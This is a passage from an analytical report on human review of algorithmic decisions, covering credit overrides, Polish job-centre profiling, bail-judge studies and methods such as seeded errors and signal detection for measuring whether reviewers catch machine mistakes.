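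Suppliers who had the slider increased their departures from the recommended credit line by 18% more than the others did. They moved credit between customers without lending more overall, and their upward adjustments were larger on average than their downward ones.

| Customers | Result for suppliers with the slider |
|---|---|
| All | Better payment behaviour and later credit scores |
| Private firms with no public accounts or social media | Better, and the source of the overall gain |
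| Public firms, and private firms on social media | No detectable difference |
| Firms that several suppliers were competing for | Worse credit risk, but more future sales |

The second and third rows fit the idea that people help when they have information the model lacks. A supplier who visits a small workshop every month may know a good deal about it that no database contains. Costello and colleagues suggest that once the workshop has a social media account, the model can get enough information without the supplier's help.

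The last row shows that suppliers made worse decisions, measured by credit risk, about customers they were competing for. These overrides may not have been mistakes, because the model predicted only late payment, and a supplier may sensibly accept some late payment in return for more orders. Before a lender counts such an override as an error, it has to check whether the officer was pursuing a goal that the score doesn't measure.

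Adjustable credit lines also ease the problem of missing outcomes. A supplier that halves a customer's credit line can still see whether the customer pays, which it couldn't if it refused credit altogether.

The trial has some limits. It followed lending only until February 2019, about three months after the slider appeared. One of the two measures of success was the customer's later credit score, which comes from the same kind of model the suppliers were adjusting. The payment record is therefore the better evidence. Costello also sat on the platform's advisory board.

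### Professionals overseeing a biased recommender

Repayment can show whether an override made money, but a lender must also avoid discriminating. The European Commission's research centre recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany to test whether human overseers prevent discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

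The applicants were real people too. Earlier, 528 members of the public had added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan, saw it triple and chose how much to pay back. The researchers trained models on the results. A "generic" model used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while a "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 saw grades from the fair model and 477 saw grades from the generic one. The researchers told those with AI which kind of model they had, and warned the generic group that relying on its grades might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

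| AI shown | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| None | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair | No detectable preference | Bias remained |
| Generic, which favoured men and Germans | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The professionals followed the fair model no more often than the discriminatory one. They didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission's account of the project, therefore reports that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". But the generic model's grades turned a preference for women into a preference for men, so a recommender can shift the overall pattern of decisions even when people often override it.

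Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that overseers overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own discriminatory preferences. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the AI didn't strengthen the effect of those preferences, though it didn't remove it either. In their regressions, people's stated preferences affected their choices about as much without an AI as with one.

Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either model, including the discriminatory one. In the researchers' checks, the discriminatory model predicted performance with about 92% accuracy, against 85% for the fair one, though both figures may be too high because the team had no separate test data. A bank that judged overrides only by later repayment could therefore mark down an officer who resisted a discriminatory recommendation. It would have to check separately whether overrides favour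 some groups, as FICO advises for high-side overrides.

The task was artificial, with small payments and applicants reduced to six lines in a table. In interviews and workshops afterwards, 13 of the professionals said they wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair, so an institution can't count on its reviewers to resist a bias that seems to serve its goals.

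### What grading can and can't borrow

Reason codes would transfer easily to grading. The reviewer who raises the receipts essay from 2 to 5 could choose "form not covered by the rubric". Other codes might be "page missing from the scan", "suspected AI writing" and "comments contradict the score". The last would be worth having because contradictions were a useful signal in the loan experiment. A program that praises an essay's structure but marks it down for organisation gives a reviewer the same kind of clue. If reviewers chose the rubric code for half of all overrides, the university would know to revise the rubric.

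Universities could also calculate separate rates for upward and downward overrides, as lenders do. A single rate would not show that a reviewer raises many low scores but almost never lowers a high one.

Outcome tracking is harder to copy from lending. Admissions comes closest, since a university can follow how the students it admits get on, but like a bank, it doesn't learn how the applicants it rejected would have done. Even for admitted students, later results are weak evidence of whether an essay was scored correctly. If the applicant who wrote the receipts essay went on to get a First, that would suggest the university was right to admit him, but the essay might still have deserved a 2 under the rubric.

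An exam mark records how good a piece of work was and doesn't forecast anything, so there is usually no later outcome to check it against. A student's results the following year depend on teaching, health and effort, and the mark itself can affect them, for example by keeping the student off a course. The nearest substitute for repayment is a careful new mark from experts who haven't seen the earlier ones. This is less reliable than a repayment record because experts disagree with each other.

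Graders have one advantage over lenders, because a bank cannot find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, but a rejected essay is still on file. Experts can mark it again whether the reviewer raised the machine's score, lowered it or left it alone.

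## Job centres where clerks almost never changed the result

From 2014 to 2019, clerks in Poland's job centres interviewed each unemployed person, and software used the answers to recommend one of three profiles, which determined the help on offer. Clerks could change the recommendation, but in the first six months they accepted 99.4% of them. Nobody recorded the interviews, so experts couldn't re-mark them later as they could an essay.

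### How 24 answers became a profile

Profile II gave access to almost everything a job centre had, including training and subsidised work. Profile I was for people likely to find a job on their own and mostly offered help with finding vacancies. Profile III was for people the software rated furthest from work, but its programmes were hardly available in practice. Poland's audit office later concluded that this lack of support helped entrench unemployment in the group.

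The Polish Constitutional Tribunal's judgment on the scheme, *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16* (2018), describes the calculation. The software took eight of the 24 answers, such as age and education, from the person's registration. The clerk entered the other 16 during the interview, matching what jobseekers said in their own words to a fixed list of options. Answers earned up to 8 points towards "distance from the labour market", "readiness" to work or both, with more points meaning worse prospects. The software then weighted the two totals and compared the result with fixed boundaries.

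A clerk who disagreed could choose another profile, but had to enter a detailed justification. Accepting the software's choice required no reason.

### Where the 0.58% comes from

Clerks are usually said to have changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), trace this figure to a labour ministry report that covers only 2014. In the first half-year, 51.7% of clerks never changed a profile, and in 32% of offices no clerk did.

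Clerks probably changed results more often later. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) puts the rate below 4%, citing *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022).

Many of the 51.7% of clerks who never changed a result may have been no more passive than their colleagues. If clerks change 0.58% of results, a clerk who sees 120 people has an even chance of changing none.

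Chance is a much weaker explanation for whole offices. An office that profiled 1,000 people at the average rate would make about six changes, and the probability of it making none would be about 0.3%. Even in late 2017, when unemployment was much lower, the average office had roughly 3,000 people on its register.

The Tribunal also cites data that the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, collected from 35 offices. Staff in some offices changed profiles fairly often and on their own initiative, while staff in others almost never did, or did so only if the jobseeker asked in writing. Offices with similar numbers of unemployed people differed considerably. They all used the same software, so the differences probably come from local practice rather than the software's accuracy.

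### Why clerks left results alone

The required justification is the most obvious deterrent. The ministry knew that staff were avoiding changes, and in November 2014 it wrote to job centres about measures to encourage overrides, including a list of ready-made reasons.

Lack of time probably made this worse, since a busy clerk had good reason to avoid extra writing. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues learned unofficially that the ministry saw profiling partly as a way to cope with staff shortages.

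Clerks may also have believed that the software was more objective than they were. The ministry promoted it as a remedy for subjective decisions, so a clerk who overrode it risked seeming subjective. But of the 327 job centres that answered a survey in 2016, 44.6% said that profiling did not help them direct support better, and another 21.4% found it hard to say, according to the memorandum explaining the bill to end profiling, published by the Sejm, the lower house of parliament. The offices' answers may not reflect what individual clerks thought, but they suggest that staff, like the Greek teachers, could accept a machine's results without trusting it much.

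Clerks may also have seen no point in changing a profile when there was little help to give. In 2011, before the scheme began, fewer than 13 in 100 registered unemployed people received any training, subsidised work or similar support.

In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) finds that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all shaped how Polish clerks supervised the tool. She argues that research on oversight has focused on cognitive limits and neglected such circumstances.

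A survey in 2019 asked one clerk in each of 190 offices what they did when a result seemed wrong.

| How often the clerk corrected it | Share of clerks |
|---|---|
| Always | 18% |
| Mostly | 40% |
| About half the time | 9% |
| Mostly not | 24% |
| Never | 9% |

So a third of clerks usually or always left in place a result they thought was wrong. That is a serious failure of oversight, but it isn't enough to explain the low override rate, which depends on two things:

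override rate = share of results the clerk thinks are wrong × share of those the clerk changes

If "mostly" means 75% of the time and "mostly not" means 25%, clerks changed about 58% of the results they thought were wrong. With an override rate of at most 4%, they would have thought at most about 7% of results were wrong (0.04 ÷ 0.58). That share would be higher if clerks exaggerated how often they stepped in. But if what they reported is roughly accurate, they saw nothing to correct in most of the results they accepted. They may have been right, not looked closely, or already dealt with the problem while entering the answers.

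### Correcting the answers instead of the profile

Suppose a woman tells the clerk that she wants help finding work and also needs to register to claim social assistance. The software accepts only one main reason for registering, and social assistance is among the answers that add the most points. A clerk who thinks she belongs in profile II can enter help finding work as the reason, which keeps her score down. If the software then recommends profile II, the clerk accepts it, and the log records agreement.

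Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur report that clerks sometimes used data entry to influence the result. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, reports that many clerks treated the computer as the decision-maker, others used the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted it to what the jobseeker expected.

Clerks had many opportunities to do this. In the 2019 survey, 61% said that in at least half of their interviews they met a situation the list of answers did not cover. For example, the list of obstacles to finding work had no entry for homelessness or a criminal record, though jobseekers mentioned both. Picking the nearest option could decide a jobseeker's profile even if the clerk was not trying to manipulate the score.

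This kind of informal correction may disappear. *Digital Welfare & the Limits of Human Oversight* (Tuite, 2026) notes that public employment services are increasingly moving towards large language models. If a model sorts the jobseeker's answers into categories, the clerk can correct the result only by overriding it. The override rate could then rise even if clerks disagreed with the software no more often than before.

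### Were the profiles usually right?

The ministry took the low rate of changes as evidence that the tool worked, and its internal reports treated the absence of mass objections from staff the same way. This reasoning was circular, because the ministry was counting the agreement of staff who had accepted the results on its authority.

There was little other evidence. The ministry relied on Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a set of answers moves together, not whether the resulting profile suits the person. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues found that the ministry's analysts had adjusted the points to raise this statistic. A person who spoke no foreign language got 7 points, while someone who had been out of work for one to two years got 2.

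The ministry also decided in advance what share of people each profile should contain. It first aimed for 20% in profile I, 60% in II and 20% in III, then changed the target to 15–70–15 and adjusted the formula in 2015. It estimated that the changes would affect the profiles of more than 10% of unemployed people.

If each person had one right profile, at least one version of the formula was wrong for everyone in that 10%, so the two versions' error rates must add up to at least 10%. Clerks changed 0.58% of profiles under the first version and, if the later figure applies to the second, fewer than 4% under the second. Even if every change corrected an error, they would have missed more errors than they fixed. The profiles may still have been right for most people, but accuracy alone can't explain why clerks changed so few.

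Most employment services that use statistical profiling, including Austria's, predict whether people will find work, and can later check those predictions against what happened. Poland's tool was instead supposed to measure a hidden "employment potential" that nobody could observe. But even a checkable prediction would not show whether a clerk's override was right. If a clerk moves a man into a group that gets training and he finds a job, the model's prediction may have been wrong, or the training may have helped him.

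Neither Austria nor Poland gave jobseekers a right to appeal against their profile. The Polish minister told the Tribunal that people could ask for a new profile at any time, but they had to ask the same office.

### Data that would separate the explanations

The low rate does not prove that clerks rubber-stamped the results. To find out, the ministry would have needed evidence of the following kinds.

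| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The profiles were usually right | A second adviser interviews a random sample without seeing the profile and nearly always chooses the same one |
| Clerks steered the answers | Scores cluster just on one side of a boundary, and the cluster moves when the boundary does |
| Clerks disagreed but avoided the paperwork | Changes jump when giving a reason becomes easier |
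| Clerks did not really consider the result | The second adviser often disagrees, scores don't cluster, and easier paperwork makes no difference |

The ministry could have run the second check on data it already had, by comparing points from before and after the 2015 adjustment. The eight automatic answers offered a comparison because clerks couldn't use them to influence the score. If only the points from the other 16 answers shifted to keep people on one side of the new boundary, somebody was probably choosing answers to get a particular result. That might have been the jobseekers, who also tried to game the system.

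One published figure is weak evidence of steering. From 2015 to 2019, about 2% of people were in profile I, although the formula was designed to put 15% there. Clerks may have entered answers that moved people into profile II, where more help was available. But unemployment was also falling, and the people who leave the register first are usually those most likely to find work. Their leaving would explain both why profile I was so small and why profile III held about 30% of people, twice its target.

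There were no recordings of the interviews, so it was hard for anyone to check whether clerks had recorded the answers fairly. The minister used the lack of recordings as an argument against appeals, saying that an appeal body would have to judge a conversation it had no record of.

### The effort of disagreeing

Polish clerks had to do more work to override a result than to accept it. Other systems divide the effort differently.

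| System | To accept | To override | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres, 2014 | No reason needed | Detailed written reason | 0.58% of all results |
| Michigan essay feedback | Leave the rating alone | One click | 11.3% of all ratings |
| Allegheny's mandatory label | No approval needed | Supervisor's approval | About a third of labelled cases |
| Ghanaian fellowship essays | Enter a grade again | Enter a grade again | 80.6% of disagreements |

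The last two rates can't be compared directly with the first two, because they cover only cases with a particular label or an initial disagreement. The tasks also differ, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of effort. Allegheny's workers needed someone else's permission and still overrode the tool far more often than Polish clerks did. They had a new allegation that the score didn't include, and a strong reason to care about the result.

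Having to justify an override in writing is most likely to deter reviewers whose doubts are mild. A clerk who is sure that a profile will shut someone out of a course they need may write the justification anyway, but one who thinks profile II would suit the person slightly better than profile III probably won't. The requirement therefore filters out weak objections, which is useful if they are mostly mistaken. But it also filters out correct objections that are hard to put into words, especially when the office is busy.

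The list of ready-made reasons made it easier for clerks to override a result. If it caused the whole rise in the override rate, from 0.58% to just under 4%, it increased the rate almost sevenfold. But clerks were also gaining experience, and the ministry changed the formula soon afterwards. Giving the list to a random half of offices a few months before the rest would have shown how much of the rise came from reduced effort.

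But an easy list makes careless changes easier too. Human-first review would also even out the effort, because the clerk would have to choose a profile whether or not the software agreed.

### The ruling that ended the scheme

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled on 6 June 2018 in a case brought by the country's ombudsman. According to the official English text, *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018), the judges unanimously upheld the lack of a separate appeal against a profile. But they struck down the provision that left the profiling rules to a ministerial regulation, because the constitution requires parliament to regulate the collection of personal data by statute. The provision was to lapse 12 months after the judgment was published.

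The judges did not have to decide whether the clerks' involvement was genuine. The data protection authority had warned that the law did not rule out profiles based solely on automated processing and provided no safeguards for such cases. This was a realistic concern, since clerks accepted 99.4% of the system's results in the early months.

The government then chose to abolish profiling instead of moving the rules into a statute, and proposed ending it on 14 June 2019. In its memorandum, it gave the ruling as the main reason and also cited the survey of job centres and criticism from the audit office and others. Auditors had found that jobseekers in most of the offices they inspected had trouble understanding some of the questions, which could lead to the wrong profile. The government did not list the clerks' failure to correct such profiles among its reasons.

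## How to test whether human review catches errors

To find out whether reviewers catch errors, an office needs some cases where it knows the right answer. Poland's labour ministry, for example, knew how often clerks changed a profile but not how often a change was needed. An office can plant cases with known answers, ask experts to re-mark a sample, or wait for outcomes, as banks do when they track loan defaults.

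*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance with the AI Act's oversight rules. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that reviewers know about over-reliance and have a stop button, or an empirical test can measure how many faulty outputs reviewers detect and correct while they work. The checklist is much cheaper, but a reviewer could pass it and still approve every wrong score. Langer and colleagues suggest adding a test where the checklist gives no clear result. EDPS (2025) defines effective oversight as requiring "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes", which only a test could show.

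### Six measures and what they need

| Measure | Formula | What the office needs |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | scores changed ÷ scores reviewed | The log |
| Review time | median time from opening a case to deciding it | Timestamps |
| Catch rate | seeded errors corrected ÷ seeded errors shown | Seeded cases |
| False override rate | right scores changed ÷ right scores shown | Scores known to be right |
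| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | switches to the machine's right answer ÷ cases where the reviewer was wrong at first and the machine was right | First and final answers, and the right answer |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | right first answers kept ÷ cases where the reviewer was right at first and the machine was wrong | First and final answers, and the right answer |

A seeded case has a known right answer and a deliberately wrong machine score, and the office places it in the reviewer's ordinary workload.

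Most software already records the data for the first two measures, but neither measures whether a decision was right. Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues warn against confusing how much people rely on an AI with how good their decisions are. Review time can reveal rubber-stamping, since a reader who closes a 600-word essay after ten seconds hasn't read it. But it can't rule out rubber-stamping, because a reader may keep the essay open for six minutes while doing something else.

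The catch rate directly tests for undercorrection. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice that combines several kinds of data, people overrode wrong advice 40% of the time without an explanation and 38% of the time with one. Explanations still raised the overall share of appropriate responses by 2 to 4 percentage points, so an office that looked only at that figure might have thought its reviewers were catching more errors.

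A reviewer who changed every score could have a perfect catch rate, which is why the office also needs the false override rate.

### Comparing first and final answers

The two reliance ratios come from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023). They require human-first review because they use the answer each reviewer gives before seeing the machine's. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* excludes cases where the two answers already matched, since it's impossible to tell which one the reviewer relied on.

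Suppose a reader scores essays, sees the program's scores and then gives final scores. On 40 essays her first score is wrong and the program's is right, and she switches to the program's score on 12 of them. On another 50 her first score is right and the program's is wrong, and she keeps her own score on 36 of them.

RAIR = 12 ÷ 40 = 30%

RSR = 36 ÷ 50 = 72%

These are close to the results Schemmer and colleagues got when they asked people whether hotel reviews were genuine. They took the high RSR to mean that people could recognise wrong advice. But an RSR of 72% means people gave up a right answer 28% of the time, and an RAIR of 30% means they gave up a wrong answer 30% of the time. People switched about equally often whether the advice was right or wrong, so they may simply have been reluctant to change their minds.

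An office should therefore compare the two switching rates, which gives the correction rate that Kim and Khashabi used for language models:

correction rate = RAIR − (1 − RSR)

In the hotel experiment, the rate was 1.5 percentage points when people saw only the AI's answer and 8.3 points when the software also highlighted the words behind that answer. This suggests the highlighting helped people tell good advice from bad.

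*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also uses a simpler measure, the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the system's answer. It needs no answer key, so the Ghanaian fellowship could calculate it from its log (19.4%), but it doesn't show whether the reviewers were right to keep their own answers. It therefore can't establish appropriate reliance as defined in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which adopts the definition that people rely on AI appropriately if they can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. It would help if offices published the counts behind their ratios so that others could calculate different measures.

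### Sensitivity and criterion

A low catch rate can mean that a reviewer can't tell wrong scores from right ones, or that she can tell but rarely objects. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who check AI outputs for inaccuracy and unfairness.

The theory assumes that every score gives the reviewer some degree of doubt. Across cases, her doubt follows one bell curve for right scores and another, with a higher average, for wrong ones. She overrides a score when her doubt passes a cut-off.

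Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of her cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. An office can estimate both from the catch rate and the false override rate:

d' = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false override rate)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0. A d' of zero means the reviewer can't tell right scores from wrong ones. A positive c means she leans towards accepting, and a negative c means she leans towards objecting.

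| Reviewer | Catch rate | False override rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 55% | 6% | 1.68 | 0.71 |
| Equally perceptive, but readier to object | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| Same catch rate as the cautious one, but less perceptive | 55% | 30% | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Overrides at random | 20% | 20% | 0.00 | 0.84 |

The second reviewer catches many more errors than the first because she objects more readily, not because she is better at recognising them. She therefore also changes more correct scores to wrong ones.

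The distinction between sensitivity and criterion helps an office choose a remedy. Encouraging reviewers to speak up lowers their criterion for objecting but doesn't help those who can't see what is wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* starts with whether reviewers can detect the relevant cues. A reader who gets only a summary of each essay will have low sensitivity, however willing she is to object.

The formulas fail if a reviewer catches every seeded error or none, because z is then infinite. A common fix is to add half a case to each count of overrides and one case to each total.

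### An audit of one admissions reader

In a hypothetical audit, a university gives a reader 60 scores with planted errors and 200 scores that experts have confirmed are right. She corrects 33 of the errors and changes 12 of the right scores.

catch rate = 33 ÷ 60 = 55%

false override rate = 12 ÷ 200 = 6%

d' = z(0.55) − z(0.06) = 0.126 + 1.555 = 1.68

c = −½ × (0.126 − 1.555) = 0.71

She is much better than chance at recognising wrong scores, but she leans towards accepting them. Her accuracy alone would not reveal this lean. She handled 221 of the 260 cases correctly, but a reader who caught 45 errors and wrongly changed 24 correct scores would have the same total with a weaker lean, a criterion of only 0.25. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the same point about AI decision aids, which can change the kinds of error people make without changing their accuracy.

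The 95% interval for her catch rate runs from about 42% to 67%, so she may be missing a third of the errors or well over half. More seeded cases would narrow it:

| Seeded errors | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 | 34–74% |
| 60 | 33 | 42–67% |
| 240 | 132 | 49–61% |
| 960 | 528 | 52–58% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many cases. If the university had split the 60 errors evenly among ten readers, a reader who caught three of the six given to her would have an interval of 19–81%. A small office can therefore learn something about its readers as a group with far fewer cases than it would need to rank them.

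The audit doesn't yet show whether her review does any good, because that depends on how often the program is wrong in real work. The university chose the number of seeded errors, so they can't reveal this. Experts have to re-mark a random sample of real essays without seeing the earlier scores. If p is the share of machine scores that are wrong, and each catch replaces a wrong score with the right one, review reduces the number of errors only when:

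p × catch rate > (1 − p) × false override rate

For this reader, the program must be wrong more than 9.8% of the time.

| Machine scores that are wrong | Errors per 1,000 before review | Errors after review | Her override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 80 | 8% |
| 10% | 100 | 99 | 11% |
| 20% | 200 | 138 | 16% |

When a scoring program is accurate, a reviewer who changes 6% of its right scores does more harm than good, even if she is nine times as likely to change a wrong score as a right one. There are so many more right scores than wrong ones that she spoils more scores than she corrects.

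Her lean towards accepting may not even be strong enough. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply signal detection to people who check AI work. In this framework the best criterion depends on the error rate and on how bad each mistake is:

best c = ln[(1 − p) ÷ p × cost of spoiling a right score ÷ cost of missing an error] ÷ d'

If one score in ten is wrong, and missing an error is as bad as spoiling a right score, the best criterion is ln(9) ÷ 1.68, or 1.31. At that criterion, she would catch only 32% of errors but spoil just 1.6% of right scores, leaving 82 errors per 1,000 scores instead of 99. Her actual criterion of 0.71 would be about right if missing an error were 2.7 times as bad as spoiling a right score. The university needs to decide how to weigh these two mistakes before telling her to override more often.

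### Seeding as airports do it

Airports have long experience with seeding. Their software projects stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs onto images of real bags. When a screener spots one, the software tells them it was fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that many airports judge screeners by the share of fakes they detect. Under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they screen bags again. At the European airport in the study, screeners caught 88% of the fakes.

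An admissions office could adapt this by taking anonymised applications from a past year and having experts agree on their scores. The software would mix these applications in with current ones, showing some with a wrong machine score and others with the right one. It would record what the reader did and then remove the test cases from the queue.

Using old applications protects current applicants. If the office instead altered a current applicant's score, an error the reviewer missed could affect the decision unless the software reliably restored the right score. The fault in Allegheny's screening tool exposed real families to this risk. Reviewing old cases still takes time that could have gone to current applicants. At Virginia Tech's two minutes per essay, the 260-case audit would take nearly nine hours.

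Reviewers may also recognise the tests. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the projected images, and 34% were rated as having a visual flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for images with loose items in a tray and 8% for those with a bag. In essay scoring, a similar giveaway would be a seeded score of 2 beside comments that praise the essay. The comments have to fit the wrong score, or the test measures whether readers notice the mismatch. The office can check by asking readers afterwards which cases they think were planted. If they guess much better than chance, the measured catch rate is probably too high.

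Readers should know that the office seeds cases, but not which ones. Even knowing this much changes how they work. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T that appeared in only a tenth of the displays. People miss more targets when targets are rare, but the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained a T and pointed it out afterwards.

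Seeding errors may improve review by making reviewers more alert, but the measured catch rate would then be higher than their usual one. Becker and colleagues attribute the improvement to people expecting more targets, not to the feedback, so withholding feedback probably wouldn't remove the effect. Keeping seeded errors rare would help, but if they made up 2% of the reader's work, her 60 errors would be spread over 3,000 cases, which a small office might take years to review.

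In a second experiment, students looked for two letters, and the extra displays helped mainly with the letter that appeared in them more often. An admissions office that planted only scores that were too low might likewise train readers to look for harsh scores, and it might learn little about how they handle generous ones.

Essays are harder to test with, because experts may not agree on the right score. The office can limit the test to essays that several experts independently gave the same score, and change the machine's score so that it is wrong by at least two points. The resulting catch rate applies only to large errors on fairly conventional essays. Readers would probably catch fewer errors on essays like the receipts essay, which experts might never agree on.

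The office must also decide in advance whether a partial correction counts as catching the error, or else measure how far the reader's score is from the right one, as the Greek study did.

### Do overrides add information?

Seeding tests reviewers on errors that the office thought of. It can't show whether they improve real decisions by using information the machine doesn't have. Angelova and colleagues tested this in a study of 37,855 bail cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

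A judge may override the algorithm because she disagrees about who is dangerous, or because she is stricter or more lenient in general. To isolate the first reason, the economists compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate:

difference = misconduct rate among the people she released − estimated misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share

Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 16% of those released commit misconduct, meaning they miss a court date or are arrested again. The algorithm would release the 80% with the lowest risk scores, and the study estimates a misconduct rate of about 13.8% for roughly that group. The judge's choice of whom to release therefore raised the misconduct rate by about 2.2 percentage points. If she had kept the algorithm's ranking and only moved the cut-off, the difference would be zero.

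The algorithm would release some people whom a judge had detained, so the economists had to estimate how often those people would have committed misconduct if released. They could do this by comparing judges, who received broadly similar cases. For each risk range, they plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the judge's release rate and extended the trend to the point where everyone is released. Without this step, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

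On average, judges raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points at their existing release rates. The finding that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm is more secure than the finding that 69% did worse than random release. Random release would produce the average misconduct rate for all defendants. The study's estimate of that rate is 14.7%, with a standard error of one percentage point. The rate among defendants whom judges released was 15.9%, so the gap is only slightly larger than the standard error.

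The differences between judges don't seem to be luck, because a judge's performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise. Angelova and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions using only the information available to the algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model's imitation of them, which suggests that the other information they had was useful. The remaining judges did worse than the imitation, so they would have done better by applying their usual habits to the recorded facts alone.

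### Objections to the bail study

The method assumes that the trend across judges extends to defendants whom few judges released. To test this, Angelova and colleagues relied on the trend only as far as the most lenient judge, and beyond that point they assumed the best case for the judges. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

It also assumes that judges were trying only to prevent misconduct. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain that a judge who pursues some other aim can look like a poor forecaster. They also point out that arrests are an imperfect measure of crime because they depend partly on policing, whereas missed court dates are more reliable.

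The law in this city allowed bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which weakens the first objection. The results were similar when the economists counted only missed court dates, only violent arrests, or the social cost of each kind of misconduct. Judges may still have had aims that the law didn't allow, such as avoiding blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) found that recommendations to be lenient raised lenient bail decisions by 40% in marginal cases, separate from the effect of the information in the prediction. One possible reason is that judges can point to the recommendation if a release goes badly. If so, some harmful overrides may come from fear of blame rather than poor forecasting, and training in risk assessment wouldn't prevent them.

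Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a lower figure from Rambachan, who made weaker assumptions about what judges want and estimated that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This is a minimum and comes from different data, so it doesn't contradict the 90% figure, but it shows how much of that figure may depend on assumptions.

The strongest contrary evidence is a randomised trial in another court system. Ben-Michael (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, reports that risk scores did not make judges' cash bail decisions more accurate, and that replacing the judges with the algorithm would have made the decisions less accurate. The results may differ partly because this algorithm was harsher than the judges. Ben-Michael evaluated its actual recommendations, whereas Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed. An algorithm can rank people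 well and still make poor recommendations because its cut-off is in the wrong place. The tools and the courts also differed, so neither result shows whether judges in a third court should defer to an algorithm.

Angelova and colleagues say their method is harder to apply to college admissions because a university has several legitimate aims. An admissions reader may favour an applicant with lower predicted grades to make the class more varied, and a comparison based on later grades would count that choice as a mistake.

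Exam marking has a narrower aim, and every script is still available, so an office can run a simpler test. It takes a random sample of reviewed scripts, including those where the reviewer accepted the machine's mark, and has experts mark them without seeing either mark. It then fits this equation:

expert mark = a + b × machine mark + k × reviewer's final mark

If k is close to zero, the reviewer's mark adds no information beyond the machine's mark. If k is clearly positive, she has noticed something the machine missed. Her overrides may still be too large or too frequent. If so, a weighted average of the two marks would be closer to the experts' marks than her final mark is.

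## When a system should defer, contest or flag

An office that has audited its reviewers knows roughly how often their overrides are wrong. It can then decide how the software should respond to an override, and the best response may differ by type of case.

### What each response can and can't fix

Deferring keeps the decision with one identifiable person. If the applicant who wrote the receipts essay asks why he got a 5, the reviewer can tell him, and nobody can claim that the software decided. Deferring is also quick, and it works well where reviewers mostly override for good reasons. But mistaken and biased overrides go through as easily as good ones. A reviewer who marks down applicants from a certain kind of school can keep doing so all season. If the institution retrains its software on human scores, a bad override can also affect the scores of essays the reviewer never sees.

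Contesting an override can catch a mistake before the score counts. The reviewer still has the essay open, so if she entered a score in the wrong applicant's file or overlooked a line of the rubric, she can correct it in seconds. But being questioned can also lead her to abandon a good decision. Polish clerks rarely changed a result when they had to justify the change, and a tired reader may likewise let a doubtful score stand to avoid having to justify changing it.

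If a prompt to reconsider makes reviewers withdraw a quarter of their wrong overrides and a quarter of their right ones, it reduces errors only when more than half of all overrides are wrong. A better prompt would lead reviewers to withdraw mainly wrong overrides, so it should give the reviewer something to check, such as a paragraph she may have missed. If she keeps her score after checking, the software should record it and stop objecting, because continuing until she gives up would in practice take the decision away from her.

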